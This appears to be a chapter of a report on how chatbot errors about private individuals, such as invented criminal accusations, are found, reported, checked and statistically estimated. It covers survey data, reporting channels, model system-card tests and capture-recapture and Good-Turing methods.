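The strength score measures recognition, so a high score can accompany a false biography. Digital Today reports that the site marks possible hallucinations, but the marks are not reliable. Tech Stackups' *Are You in the Weights?* quotes users who checked their own names on the site. One, George McBay, found that even the unmarked entries were wrong for him, including one about a chemist with a similar name. Another found real details about himself mixed with companies he had never heard of. The absence of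 a mark therefore doesn't show that an entry is accurate, and an entry that is wrong for the user may accurately describe a namesake.

### How many people ask

No one appears to have measured what share of people ask chatbots about themselves, but surveys of chatbot use give an upper limit. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) reports that about half of American adults have used a chatbot, and *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) puts the figure at 49%, up from 33% in 2024. Adults who have never used one cannot have made a self-query, although a model can still make false claims about them.

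Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026) shows that 61% of Americans aged 18 to 29 had used ChatGPT as of February 2026, compared with 19% of those aged 65 and over. If one user in ten made a self-query in a given period, regardless of age, about 6% of the youngest group and 2% of the oldest would make one.

Many more people say they are interested in asking about themselves than would plausibly do it. In the survey of 155 EU residents, 60% wanted to use a tool like LMP2 and another 20% said they might. But the respondents regularly take part in online studies, and they were reacting to a tool a researcher had just described rather than thinking of the question themselves.

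An organiser who needs a measured figure for how many people ask chatbots about themselves could add a question to an existing survey, such as "In the past three months, have you asked a chatbot about yourself by name?" The words "by name" exclude people who only asked an assistant what it remembered about them. A chatbot company could also count how often users ask about the name on their account, though this count would miss anyone who logs out or uses a pseudonym.

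### Volunteers and everyone else

People who volunteer to check something about themselves may differ from those who don't, and the difference may be related to the errors. If a share $\pi$ of the population has an error, and people with errors are $w$ times as likely to volunteer as people without, the share of volunteers with an error is

$$\frac{w\pi}{w\pi + 1 - \pi}$$

With $\pi$ at 20% and $w$ at 2, a third of the volunteers would have an error.

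Two checks of American credit reports show how hard it is to measure this bias. In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission reported to Congress on a study of 1,001 people its researchers had recruited from a random sample of consumers. With expert help, 26% identified at least one error that might affect their credit score. In 2021 Consumer Reports, a non-profit that tests products, asked for volunteers to check their own reports. Nearly 6,000 did, and 34% found at least one error.

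The two checks counted different things. If they had counted the same things, people with errors would need to be only about 1.5 times as likely to volunteer as people without them to explain the gap. The volunteers' 34% includes mistakes in personal information, such as a wrong address, and only 11% of the volunteers found errors in their account information. On that narrower measure, the volunteers found fewer errors than the random sample, perhaps because they had no expert to help them. The comparison is a good reason not to treat the 34% as a national rate, but it does not isolate the effect of volunteering. The Commission's sample was also partly self-selected, since people could decline the invitation.

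Self-queries could make errors look more common or rarer than they are. People who have already heard of a false claim about themselves are more likely to respond to a public appeal, which would make errors look too common. An appeal on a technology website would mostly reach software engineers, which could make errors look too rare.

The people most likely to have a serious error may also be among the least likely to ask:

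- Namesakes of offenders may not know that the offender exists. If they do know, they may assume that a chatbot can tell the two apart.
- Court reporters, crime novelists, lawyers and academics who study abuse may think of themselves as authors of the record and see no reason to check.
- People who don't use chatbots can still lose a job or a flat because of what one tells somebody else.
- Children depend on an adult to ask. The answer about Holmen also contained false claims about his sons, who could hardly have been expected to look for them.

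People with an old conviction may have another reason not to ask a model about themselves. They might fear that it will correctly report the conviction, and so never discover that it has added a worse offence.

### Ways of finding people to ask

An organiser can recruit people in four main ways, which suit different purposes.

| Method | Whom it reaches | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
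| Open call | People who are interested, worried or already affected | Finding examples quickly and cheaply | The share with errors says little about the population |
| Random invitation | A cross-section, if enough people accept | Estimating how common errors are | Very few affected people in the sample |
| Targeted invitation | Groups with a known reason for risk | Finding serious errors with few participants | Misses risks that nobody has thought of |
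| Asking on another's behalf | Non-users, children and people who would not ask | Seeing the answer that a stranger gets | Needs consent, and the asker may not recognise an error |

Targeted invitations can reach far more affected people than random ones. Suppose that the model makes a false accusation about one person in 10,000, and that half of these errors concern the 1% of the population who share a name with an offender or write about crime. Within that 1%, the prevalence is one in 200. A targeted sample of 3,000 would contain 15 affected people on average, compared with 0.3 in a random sample. If each person asked once and the elicitation probability was 0.2, an average of three people in the targeted sample would see an error, compared with 0.06 in the random one. The concentration of errors here is invented, but a much weaker one would still favour targeting if the aim is class detection.

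A targeted sample cannot by itself show how common errors are in the whole population. An organiser who also needs that estimate can invite a random sample and keep the two sets of answers separate.

Targeted invitations need careful wording, because a letter telling someone they share a name with a sex offender may distress them, and anyone else who opens it may misunderstand. An invitation sent through a professional body or trade union avoids this, because it can go to all court reporters or social workers without singling anyone out. To reach namesakes, a general invitation to people with common surnames is less efficient but much safer.

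Asking on someone else's behalf works best when the two people know each other. A parent can ask about a child, and a librarian or advice worker can ask for somebody who doesn't use chatbots. A professional body could also ask about each member who agrees and send that member the answers to check. An organisation that asks about a long list of people without involving them is running a name probe, and it lacks the knowledge of each person that makes a self-query useful.

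Consent matters because people can use the same questions to snoop on others. Chen and colleagues used an automated web-search agent to build profiles of people from minimal personal information. Each profile took under ten minutes and cost less than $3, and over 90% of the facts were correct. Staufer and Morehouse made LMP2's users agree not to look up anyone else. Similarly, helpers should look up other people only if those people have asked for their help, and should delete the answers from their own accounts once the person has a copy.

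## Collecting and checking user reports

A person whom a chatbot falsely describes as a convicted murderer should save the whole conversation at once, because the next answer may be harmless. They then need to report the error to someone who can act on it. Few people have ever reported a chatbot's answer, and the available channels differ in who reads the report and what that reader can do.

### Where a report can go

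The quickest way to report an error is the feedback button under the answer. From a thumbs-down, the company learns which answer the user disliked, and some services add a short menu of reasons. But this doesn't identify the false sentence in a four-paragraph biography, and the reason "incorrect" covers both a wrong birthday and an invented murder. If there is a comment box, the user should quote the false sentence and state that the answer is about them.

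Companies also have reporting forms, but many are meant for problems other than false claims about people. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI faults. AI developers ran four of them, and three of those were for security vulnerabilities, not for errors such as a false biography. The fourth, OpenAI's form for reporting content, had six to nine required fields and did not allow anonymous reports. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know that OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels existed, so an ordinary user is unlikely to find the right one.

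A privacy request asks the company to correct or erase personal data. In the European Union it has legal force, and the company normally has a month to reply. To act on the request, the company needs the person's name, the exact question, the answer and some evidence that the answer is wrong. noyb reports poor results from this route and also accuses OpenAI of ignoring the legal right of access, which entitles people to see what data the company holds about them. Someone who gets an unsatisfactory reply can complain to the national data-protection authority, as Holmen did.

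A public incident database has no power over the company, but it lets other people see the case. The AI Incident Database accepts anonymous reports about any AI system, through a form with seven compulsory fields. Its editors decide how to classify each case, which affects who finds it. They filed The Register's article about Hanff's invented death under an incident titled "ChatGPT Provided Non-Existent Citations and Links when Prompted by Users", so a researcher who searched the titles for false claims about people would miss it.

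Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI so that a reporter can fill in one form and send it to several organisations. The form first asks whether the fault has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could exploit it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which questions follow. Only six of up to 30 fields are compulsory. The reporter can download the finished report without sending it to anyone, or choose recipients from a list of developers, security agencies and databases. The form's definition of a "flaw", taken from a 2025 paper that Longpre also led, is broad enough to cover a false claim about one person.

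Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the system increases reporting. They consulted 49 experts and had security researchers try early versions, so it is unknown how well the public could use it. The system also does not file legal complaints. Sharing a report helps most when several assistants could make the same error, for example because they all draw on the same mistaken web page. If one model generated the claim on its own, other developers gain little from the person's name, but they could still learn that court reporters are at risk of such errors.

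| Channel | Who receives the report | What it must contain | What is known of the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback button | The company | A click, sometimes with a reason | OpenAI tests later models on some flagged conversations |
| Company form or privacy request | Support or privacy staff | Name, question, answer and evidence | Holmen got a template reply |
| Data-protection complaint | A national regulator | The same, plus the company's reply if there was one | The regulator can order a correction or impose a fine, but may take a long time |
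| Public incident database | Editors, then anyone | Seven fields in the AI Incident Database | Publication, with no duty on the company to act |
| Shared disclosure system | Organisations the reporter chooses | Six fields in FLARE-AI | No measured results yet |

### How often people report

The worked example assumed a reporting rate of 10% for illustration. Nobody has measured how often people report false claims about individuals, but several studies have counted how often people rate a chatbot's answers.

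*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of conversations between 372 Google programmers and the company's internal coding assistant. The programmers used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button on about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Those ratings came from about 2% of conversations.

Most of the 36,000 turns presumably contained nothing worth reporting, so 0.6% is not a reporting rate. In the same study, Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the tone of the programmers' follow-up messages. It labelled about 8% of all turns (roughly 2,900) as positive or negative, most of them negative. Only 32 of those turns, about 1%, also had a rating from the button, so even programmers who expressed annoyance or pleasure in writing rarely pressed it. However, the tone labels matched human judgement only 75% of the time, and a programmer irritated by faulty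 code has much less reason to report it than someone accused of murder.

People give far more ratings in some settings. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) describes conversations with a research chatbot in which 31% of users rated at least one message. The ratings covered just under 5% of the chatbot's messages, about eight times the share at Google. But these users had chosen to try a research system and agreed to share their conversations. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reports that paid workers who reviewed such ratings agreed with 79% of the thumbs-down and disagreed with the rest, so a company can't treat every flag as an error.

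Many more people complain in the conversation itself. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) found feedback in 454 of 1,000 multi-turn conversations from one public collection and 485 of 1,000 from another. A company could search its records for corrections, such as a user asking about a name and then replying that they are that person and have never been to prison. This would find affected people who never looked for a form, but it would also mean reading private conversations for a purpose users may not expect.

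Such comments are often hard to use. According to *Feedback by Design* (2026), earlier research found that most of the usable ones are short retries and follow-ups. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) calls this feedback noisy as a training signal and considers whether some complaints come from unclear questions or refusals rather than bad answers. But *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) argues that users supply information a model could not work out for itself. This is true of many self-queries. For example, a model could not have learned from Holmen's question that his sons were alive.

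#### The comparison with drug side effects

Drug regulators also depend on people who notice harm and choose to report it. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviews 37 studies from 12 countries. In each study, researchers looked intensively for side effects and then counted how many had reached the official reporting system. A median of 94% went unreported, and the middle half of the results lay between 82% and 98%.

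Even serious drug side effects often went unreported. In five studies of general practice, a median of 95% of all side effects and 80% of the more serious ones went unreported. In five hospital studies, the median was 95% even for serious ones. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* notes that Canada's national programme received reports of only 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction. But it also cites an Australian hospital that reported 71.6% of its severe skin reactions, so the rate depends heavily on who is responsible for reporting.

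The 94% figure is an analogy for AI errors, not an estimate of how many go unreported. The drug researchers counted every side effect they found, including those that the patient and doctor had not recognised, whereas the reporting rate $r$ in the formula for self-queries covers only people who have already seen the error. This should make $r$ higher. People who read about their own invented conviction also know that it is false and which chatbot produced it, while a patient with a rash may not suspect the drug. But doctors often have a professional duty to report and an official place to do so, and chatbot users usually have neither. Even for drugs, *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* describes the extent of under-reporting as unknown and says it may vary between drugs.

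The reporting rate strongly affects what a company can learn. In the worked example with 100 million people, a 10% rate gave a 99% chance of at least one confirmed report. A 6% rate would lower that chance to 95%, and a 1% rate would lower it to 39%.

The reasons patients don't report side effects probably apply to AI errors better than the rate does. Costa, Abeijon and colleagues (2023), in *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients*, reviewed 13 studies. In ten of them, patients did not recognise a side effect, did not know that they could report it or did not know how. In six, some put off reporting or thought it would take too long. In the three studies that found a difference by education, people with more education were more likely to report. *Reporting, Monitoring, and Handling of Adverse Drug Reactions in Australia* puts the share of consumers who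 knew that reporting schemes existed at 10.4%. Patients also stopped reporting when nobody replied, a complaint that recurs in *Strengthening pharmacovigilance through patient reporting*.

A chatbot company could act on both problems fairly cheaply by putting a link labelled "This is about me and it is wrong" under any answer about a named person, and by telling each person who reports an error what the check found.

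### What makes a report usable

A company that receives more reports still has to make sense of them. In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) summarise their earlier study of industry practice, which found that companies often adapted crowdsourcing platforms to run user audits. Staff struggled to guide users toward productive ways of searching and to turn the results into something they could act on.

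Deng and colleagues designed WeAudit to help with both. They began by watching 11 members of the public look for harmful results from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. One participant asked for "An African man and his car", suspected a bias in the objects that appeared with people, and repeated the request with "in the U.S." and "in Africa" added. All 11 found it helpful to see results side by side. Participants noticed more when they tested places, jobs and hobbies they knew, but most did not think to do this.

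The finished tool lets users compare results, see what others have found, write a structured report and discuss or verify one another's reports. In the main study, 45 people used it for three weeks to audit Stable Diffusion, and ten industry practitioners then reviewed the output. In interviews, the practitioners said the reports were useful for reducing harm and that they could imagine using the tool in their own work. These opinions are encouraging, but nobody tested whether the reports led to repairs. The audit also covered images of social groups rather than false claims about individuals.

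Users can apply side-by-side comparison to self-queries by setting the answer about themselves beside an answer about an invented name or an answer to a different question.

Reports of targeted failures are particularly hard to connect. Suppose a court reporter complains that a chatbot called her a fraudster, a whistleblower complains that it called him corrupt, and a novelist complains that it invented a stalking conviction. If the company sorts these reports only by name or by crime, they look unrelated. If it also records how each person is connected to that type of crime, it can see that the model keeps mistaking people who describe crimes for people who commit them.

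Reports also often lack technical details. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a fault they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it (such as through a website or another company's product) and the user's location, which determines which laws apply. Most of the 12 systems requested only the model's name or left the rest to a free-text box. Recipients also wanted to know whether the reporter had gone public or was about to, since that affects how quickly they must respond, but only two systems included that question.

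### How OpenAI tests models on flagged errors

OpenAI publishes a *system card*, a safety report, with each major model. Recent cards include a test built from ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged factual errors. OpenAI removes identifying details and checks the new model's answers.

In the system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reports that the model's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than those of GPT-5.4, but that its responses were only 3% less likely to contain an error. GPT-5.5 made more claims in each response, which gave it more chances to be wrong. The error rate per response matters more to the subject of a biography, because a single false sentence can harm that person.

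Later system cards also measure whether the new model repeats the specific error the user flagged. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated flagged ones significantly less often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors overall than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat flagged ones. OpenAI warns that the test uses conversations especially prone to hallucination, so its error rates are much higher than those in ordinary use.

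This is good evidence that clicking the feedback button can have some effect, but much weaker evidence that it can affect false claims about private people.

Removing identifying details from a report probably removes what triggered the error. If a conversation began with "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?", a version without his name can't be used to test whether a new model would accuse him. OpenAI describes a related problem in the GPT-5.5 card, where it suspects that removing details from ordinary conversations caused false alarms in a separate measure of fabricated facts.

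Drawing the test conversations from complaints about the old model also favours the newer one. Suppose the old model invents convictions for 50 people and its replacement invents them for a different 50. The new model would repeat none of the reported errors, although just as many people are affected. A lower repetition rate shows that known errors have become less common, but new ones may have replaced them.

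### Checking a report

#### Reproduce the answer

The checker should first repeat the user's exact question on the same version of the model with the same settings, then try other wordings. With twenty answers, the checker has only about a 1% chance of missing an error that appears in 20% of answers, but a 67% chance of missing one that appears in 2%.

Failing to reproduce the claim is therefore not enough reason to close the case. With the user's permission, the company can look up the original conversation if it still has a record of it. An outside organisation has to rely on a shared link or a screen recording, which are harder to fake than a screenshot. If the company has withdrawn that version of the model, the saved conversation may be the only evidence left.

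#### Establish what is true

Next, someone has to check whether the claim is false, without relying on the reporter or the chatbot. Reporters may deny a real conviction. Chatbots can cite made-up sources for a false claim, as Hanff found, and asking a second chatbot only adds another guess. A court register, a criminal-record certificate or an employer's confirmation of dates is much better evidence.

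Some reports will remain undecided, perhaps because the records are closed or the reporter does not want to share them. The company should count these separately, because counting them as false would lower its confirmation rate and make the model look safer than it is. While a check is under way, it makes sense to suppress a serious accusation against a private person if nobody can find a source for it, because a short delay does little harm to other users.

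#### Find the cause

The same false statement about a person can come from a bad source, confusion with someone of the same name, or the model making it up, and each cause needs a different fix. The checker can usually tell which it is by opening any links, repeating the question with web search off, and asking the same question about an invented name.

| What the checker finds | Likely cause | Main repair |
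|---|---|---|
| A linked page makes the same false claim | Bad source | Get the publisher to correct the page |
| The linked page is accurate but concerns somebody else | Namesake error | Improve how the assistant matches pages to people |
| The linked page concerns the right person in a different role | Misreading | Improve how the assistant uses its sources |
| The claim appears with search off, and no page supports it | Invention | Train the model to decline |
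| Invented names attract similar claims | A default that applies to many names | Change the model's answers about people in general |

The evidence can be ambiguous. A claim that appears with search off may come from a false page that was in the training data but has since disappeared from the web.

#### Grade the severity

A checker should review a report of an invented child murder before one of an invented master's degree, but severity also depends on how often the claim appears, how many people are likely to ask and whether anyone is about to rely on the answer. If 50 people a year ask about a teacher and the elicitation probability of a false accusation is 0.2, about ten of them will see it. One reader may be enough to harm someone who is applying for a job that week.

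Experts who advised Longpre and colleagues wanted severity ratings to separate harm to individuals from harm to society. This distinction matters especially for targeted failures, because a company that ranks faults by the number of people affected will put nearly all such failures at the bottom of the list.

#### Look for the same fault in similar people

The cause of a confirmed error suggests who else may be affected. If the model has falsely described a court reporter as a criminal, the company or a professional body can ask other court reporters to check their own names.

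A small search can easily find nothing. Suppose one court reporter in 200 is affected by such an error, and each query about an affected person has a 20% chance of revealing it. If 200 volunteers each ask once about themselves, the chance that at least one sees an error is 18%. If each asks ten times, the chance rises to 59%. Repeating queries is more worthwhile here than in a general survey because the aim is to find affected people in a group already known to be at risk.

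#### Fix the fault and test again

The fastest fix is to block the person's name, which is reasonable for a few days in a serious case. It is a poor permanent fix, as Starbuck's case showed, and it can cut off information about everyone with the same name. Blocking also leaves the model unchanged. noyb argues that Holmen cannot be sure the false data is gone unless OpenAI retrains the entire model. A more general fix would be to train the model not to make serious accusations against anyone without a supporting source, which could also protect people who have never reported anything.

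A retest needs enough answers to show a difference. If the false claim appeared in four of 20 answers before the repair and in none of 20 afterwards, luck is an unlikely explanation. If it appeared in only two of 20 before, an unrepaired model with a 10% chance of making the claim in each answer would still produce 20 answers without it 12% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the chance is below 1%, the tester needs about 300 answers, all without the claim. Refusals and error messages don't count towards this total, because they don't show what the model would have said.

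The company should repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the search system. It should also test its other products, since Starbuck's colleague found new falsehoods through Meta's voice feature. It should count any serious false claim about the person, not only the original one, because the accusation may change, as Keene alleges it did in Google's summaries.

### False reports and repeated accusations

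Some reports will be dishonest. A user can tell a chatbot to write a crime story about a rival, crop out the instruction and submit the rest as a spontaneous accusation. The full conversation would show the instruction, so a checker should be wary of anyone who will supply only part of it. A politician might also report a true statement about their criminal conviction as false, hoping the company will block their name. This is easy when a company blocks names on request without checking the facts.

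Requiring proof of identity discourages such abuse but also deters honest reporters. Only three of the 12 systems surveyed by Longpre and colleagues allowed anonymity. A reasonable compromise is to investigate anonymous reports, since they can still reveal a new kind of error, but require proof of identity before changing the model's output about a particular person.

Checking can also spread the accusation. An investigator who asks an employer whether a member of staff is a fraudster may do more harm than the chatbot did. Asking for a neutral fact, such as the dates of employment, is safer, as is getting the person's permission first. ChatGPT uses conversations for training by default, according to noyb, so users should turn this off before they test the claim repeatedly. If the output includes a sexual image of a child, even a synthetic one, keeping or sending a copy may be a crime. The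 reporter should contact the police or a national hotline without attaching the image. Longpre and colleagues found guidance on such images in only one of the 12 systems.

In a public database, an entry such as "chatbot falsely accused a court reporter of fraud" gives researchers most of what they need. The name can stay in a private file for people who have to repeat the test. Publishing the name would create a new web page that links the person to the crime, and an assistant that searches the web may later find that page and miss the word "falsely".

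## Estimating the errors nobody reported

A monitor can learn from confirmed reports which errors people have found, but not how many remain. In principle, it could calculate the total using the formula for the chance of a confirmed report, but nobody has measured the asking and reporting rates the formula requires. Sometimes the monitor can use repeat reports instead. If new reports are mostly about people already on file, there are probably few affected people left to find, but if almost every report is about someone new, there are probably many more.

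### When several people can report the same error

Suppose a chatbot company accepts reports from anyone who comes across a false accusation, including journalists, colleagues and neighbours. In three months it confirms 120 reports about 100 people. Of those people, 85 have one report each, 10 have two and 5 have three.

If the 120 reports are shuffled, the chance that the last one concerns somebody with no other report is 85/120, or 71%. The chance that the next report will concern somebody new is roughly the same. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which Kalai and Vempala used for facts missing from training data. In *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, Good (1953) published it for samples of animals and credited Turing with the formula. The estimate needs a random sample but almost no assumptions about how common each species is.

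The 71% refers to future reports and not to people. It could come from a few hundred unreported people or from a million whom reporters almost never come across. Good mostly declined to estimate the number of unseen species, but the statistician Anne Chao later found a lower bound for it. Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, show how it follows from the Good–Turing reasoning:

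1. People with no report so far should account for about 85/120 of future reports, or 71%.
2. The ten people with two reports supplied 20 of the 120. By the same shuffling argument, the 85 people with one report should account for about 20/120 of future reports, which is 0.2% each.
3. People with no report are presumably no easier to come across than people with one. If each accounts for at most 0.2% of future reports, it takes at least 361 of them to make up 71%.

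With $f_1$ people reported once and $f_2$ reported twice, the bound on the number still unseen is

$$\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2} = \frac{85^2}{2 \times 10} \approx 361$$

(The full version multiplies this by $(n-1)/n$, where $n$ is the number of reports, which gives 358.) Adding the 100 people already known to the estimate without this factor gives at least about 461 affected people.

Chao and Colwell's formula gives a 95% interval of about 170 to 750 for the estimate of 361. This interval is for the lower bound, so the true number could be far above 750. Mao and Lindsay (2007) show in *Estimating the number of classes* that confidence intervals for such totals are necessarily one-sided, so reports can rule out a small total but not a large one.

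Chao's bound can be very loose. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example with 15 answers from a language model to a question about which oil producer is a close ally of the United States. The answers named six countries, three of them once and two of them twice. The example assumes that 21 other answers were possible, each with a 1% chance. The Good–Turing estimate of the total probability of unseen answers was 20%, close to the assumed 21%. Chao's bound on the number of unseen answers was 2.25, far below the assumed 21.

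Their main concern is that such estimates change easily when the sample is small. In the example with 120 reports, one more report about somebody who already had one would lower the bound from 361 to about 321. Copied reports can lower the bound further, because they add second reports that nobody would otherwise have made. If five people each read in the news about a different person with one report, repeated the question and sent in what they saw, the bound would fall to about 213. A reporting form should therefore ask whether the reporter already knew of the error, and the monitor should leave copies out of the calculation.

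### What software testers found

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied both estimates to *fuzzing*, in which a tool runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes. He treated each path through the program's code as a species. In one trial on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image library, the tool ran 63.6 million inputs in 12 hours and found 4,944 paths, 447 of them only once. The chance that the next input would follow a new path was therefore about seven in a million. After a week, the tool had found 5,392 paths out of an estimated 5,408.

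The early estimate of the total was much less accurate. At 12 hours, 70 paths had appeared exactly twice, so Chao's formula gave about 1,430 paths still to find. The tool found only about 450 more in the rest of the week. The formula is meant to give a lower bound, but this estimate was evidently too high, perhaps because the tool does not sample at random. It favours variations on inputs that have already reached new paths. People who report chatbot errors also depart from random sampling when they follow up on a case they have heard about.

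Seven years later, Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* that nobody had rigorously tested such estimates on large programs, because the true totals are unknown. They proposed checking whether the estimate changes when the data are regrouped. A monitor could, for example, make one estimate from the number of weeks in which each person was the subject of a report and another from the number of fortnights. The two estimates should roughly agree.

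Good–Turing estimates can also fail when one test reveals many things at once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe an imaginary program whose 100th test enters a long, unexplored stretch of code. This brings the number of code elements seen only once to 1,021. Good–Turing divides that number by the 100 tests, which gives an impossible probability of 10.21. Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that contain at least one such element. There are three, so their estimate is 3%. On real programs, their method's median error was one-fifth that of Good–Turing.

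The same problem arises when a chatbot answers with a list, as ChatGPT did when Volokh asked about law professors. A report that names five falsely accused people whom nobody else has reported should count as one report with new names, not five.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, study a problem closer to a chatbot company's. They use the Good–Turing estimate to bound the chance that a user of newly released software meets a defect that testers missed. The bound holds only on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 encounters, the estimate averaged 29% and the true value 28%, but the estimate was below the true value in 47% of runs. A safety limit based on the estimate therefore needs a margin for sampling error.

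They also warn against applying the method to public lists of bugs, because the estimate depends on how many times each bug was found, and most bugs are listed only once no matter how many users encounter them.

### Why self-reports alone give no answer

Self-reports are an extreme case of this. If only Holmen can report ChatGPT's error about him, it will appear once in the records whether ChatGPT makes it in every answer or in one out of fifty.

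Suppose 100 people each report an error about themselves. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next report concerns somebody new is 100/100, or 1. This is correct only because nobody reports twice, and it would be equally correct if only one affected person had yet to report.

Chao's formula would require dividing by zero, because nobody has two reports. Chao and Colwell give a fallback, $\frac{n-1}{n} \times \frac{f_1(f_1-1)}{2}$. When every report concerns a different person, $f_1$ equals $n$, and the fallback becomes $(n-1)^2/2$. This gives about 760 unseen people for 40 reports and 4,900 for 100. The result depends only on the number of reports, so it would be the same whether everyone affected had reported or a million people had not.

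Repeated complaints from the same person do not solve the problem. If ten of the 100 people write again after a template reply, the formula gives an estimate of about 405 unseen people, but the repeat complaints only reflect how persistent those ten people are.

Self-reports can still help estimate how many *kinds* of error remain, since two people can report the same kind. Suppose 40 self-reports fall into 12 kinds, six of which have only one report. The chance that the next self-report will show a new kind is then about 6/40, or 15%. This estimate is relevant to class detection but does not help determine how many people are affected.

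The estimate also depends on whether the monitor sorts the reports by the invented crime or by the cause of the error. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) raises the same objection to estimates from fuzzing, where it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same fault. A monitor should at least choose the categories before reading the reports.

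### Comparing two searches

To estimate the number of affected people, a monitor needs a second, independent search that can find the same people. Ecologists use this method, called *capture–recapture*, to count fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch some more. If a tenth of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish.

Suppose self-queries uncover confirmed errors about 40 people. A name probe, which puts the same questions to the model about a chosen sample of names, finds errors of the same kind about 50 people in the same population. Four people are in both groups, so self-queries found 8% of the people the probe found. If self-queries also found 8% of everyone affected, the total is 40/0.08, or 500 people.

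In general, if the searches find $n_1$ and $n_2$ people with $m$ in common, the simple estimate is $n_1n_2/m$. It can be biased in small samples, and it fails completely when $m$ is zero. Chapman's correction gives

$$\hat{N} = \frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{m+1} - 1 = \frac{41 \times 51}{5} - 1 \approx 417$$

*Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) compared six estimates in simulations of two people checking the same code for defects. It found Chapman's estimate the most suitable for deciding whether the code needed another inspection.

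The two searches found 86 different people, so Chapman's estimate implies that about 331 more were found by neither. The 8% is also a direct estimate of the case coverage of self-queries, but with only four matches, its 95% interval runs from about 2% to 19%.

The interval for the total is just as wide. The standard deviation of Chapman's estimate is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)(n_1-m)(n_2-m)}{(m+1)^2(m+2)}} \approx 152$$

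so the 95% interval runs from about 119 to 715. (The bottom of the range is barely above the 86 people already known.) One match fewer would raise the estimate to 522, and one more would lower it to about 348. If each search found twice as many people and they had 16 in common, the interval would narrow to about 300 to 660.

Getting even four matches could be difficult. In the earlier worked example, each affected person had a 0.05% chance of producing a confirmed report, so a name probe would have to find 8,000 affected people to produce an average of four matches with self-reports. Capture–recapture is therefore realistic when an organiser has persuaded a large share of some group to ask about themselves, but probably unworkable for a company that waits for complaints.

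#### Stroke deaths in Freetown

*Estimating annual deaths from stroke in adults under 70 years of age* (Youkee, Soley-Bori and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many fatal strokes a hospital register in Freetown, Sierra Leone, missed. The register contained 345 deaths. A separate household survey, in which interviewers asked families how their relatives had died, found 46. Four deaths appeared in both, the same overlap as before. Chapman's formula gives 3,251 deaths in total, with a 95% interval from 809 to 5,694.

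The researchers then considered possible errors in their estimate. Records were hard to match because spellings of names vary in Sierra Leone, reported ages are unreliable, and the 20 most common surnames covered 74% of records in one large database. If they had missed half of the true matches, the estimate would fall to 1,806. When they also allowed for wrong diagnoses in the survey, it fell to 1,268. On these figures, the hospital register had captured between 11% and 27% of the deaths.

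The survey covered a random 2.5% of households in the area, which allows a rough check. Its 46 deaths scale up to 1,840, within the range of the other estimates. A monitor can make the same check if its name probe covers a known random share of the population, after allowing for the errors the probe missed.

The study's main conclusion, that the register missed most deaths, holds under every adjustment, but the estimated total varies by a factor of more than two. An estimate of chatbot errors based on four matches would be no more precise, and a monitor would have the same trouble matching names.

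### What makes the total too high or too low

Capture–recapture assumes that both searches cover the same, unchanging group of people, that the monitor can tell which people both searches found, and that being found by one search doesn't affect the chance of being found by the other. It also assumes that at least one of the searches is equally likely to find everyone in the group.

| What goes wrong | Example | Estimated total |
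|---|---|---|
| The same people are easy for both searches to find | Well-known people look themselves up, and testers choose their names | Too low |
| One search leads to the other | Testers add a name after reading about a self-query | Too low |
| One search obstructs the other | The company blocks a name after a report, so the probe gets an error message | Too high |
| The affected people change between searches | The company updates the model | Too high |
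| The monitor misses a match | One record has a maiden name and the other a married name | Too high |
| The monitor makes a false match | Two namesakes count as one person | Too low |
| One search includes false reports | Staff count complaints that nobody has checked | Too high |
| Neither search can find some people | The error never appears in answers to "Who is this?" | Too low |

Fame could cause a particularly large error. Suppose 500 people are affected, and 100 of them are well known. Self-queries find 30% of the well-known people and 2.5% of the others, for a total of 40. The probe finds 30% and 5%, for a total of 50. These are the same counts as before, but the expected overlap is now 9.5 people instead of four, nearly all of them well known. The simple estimate would be about 210, less than half the true number.

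Choosing the probe's names at random removes much of this bias, because a private person is then as likely to be sampled as a celebrity. Some bias will remain, since both searches find errors more easily when they appear often in the answers.

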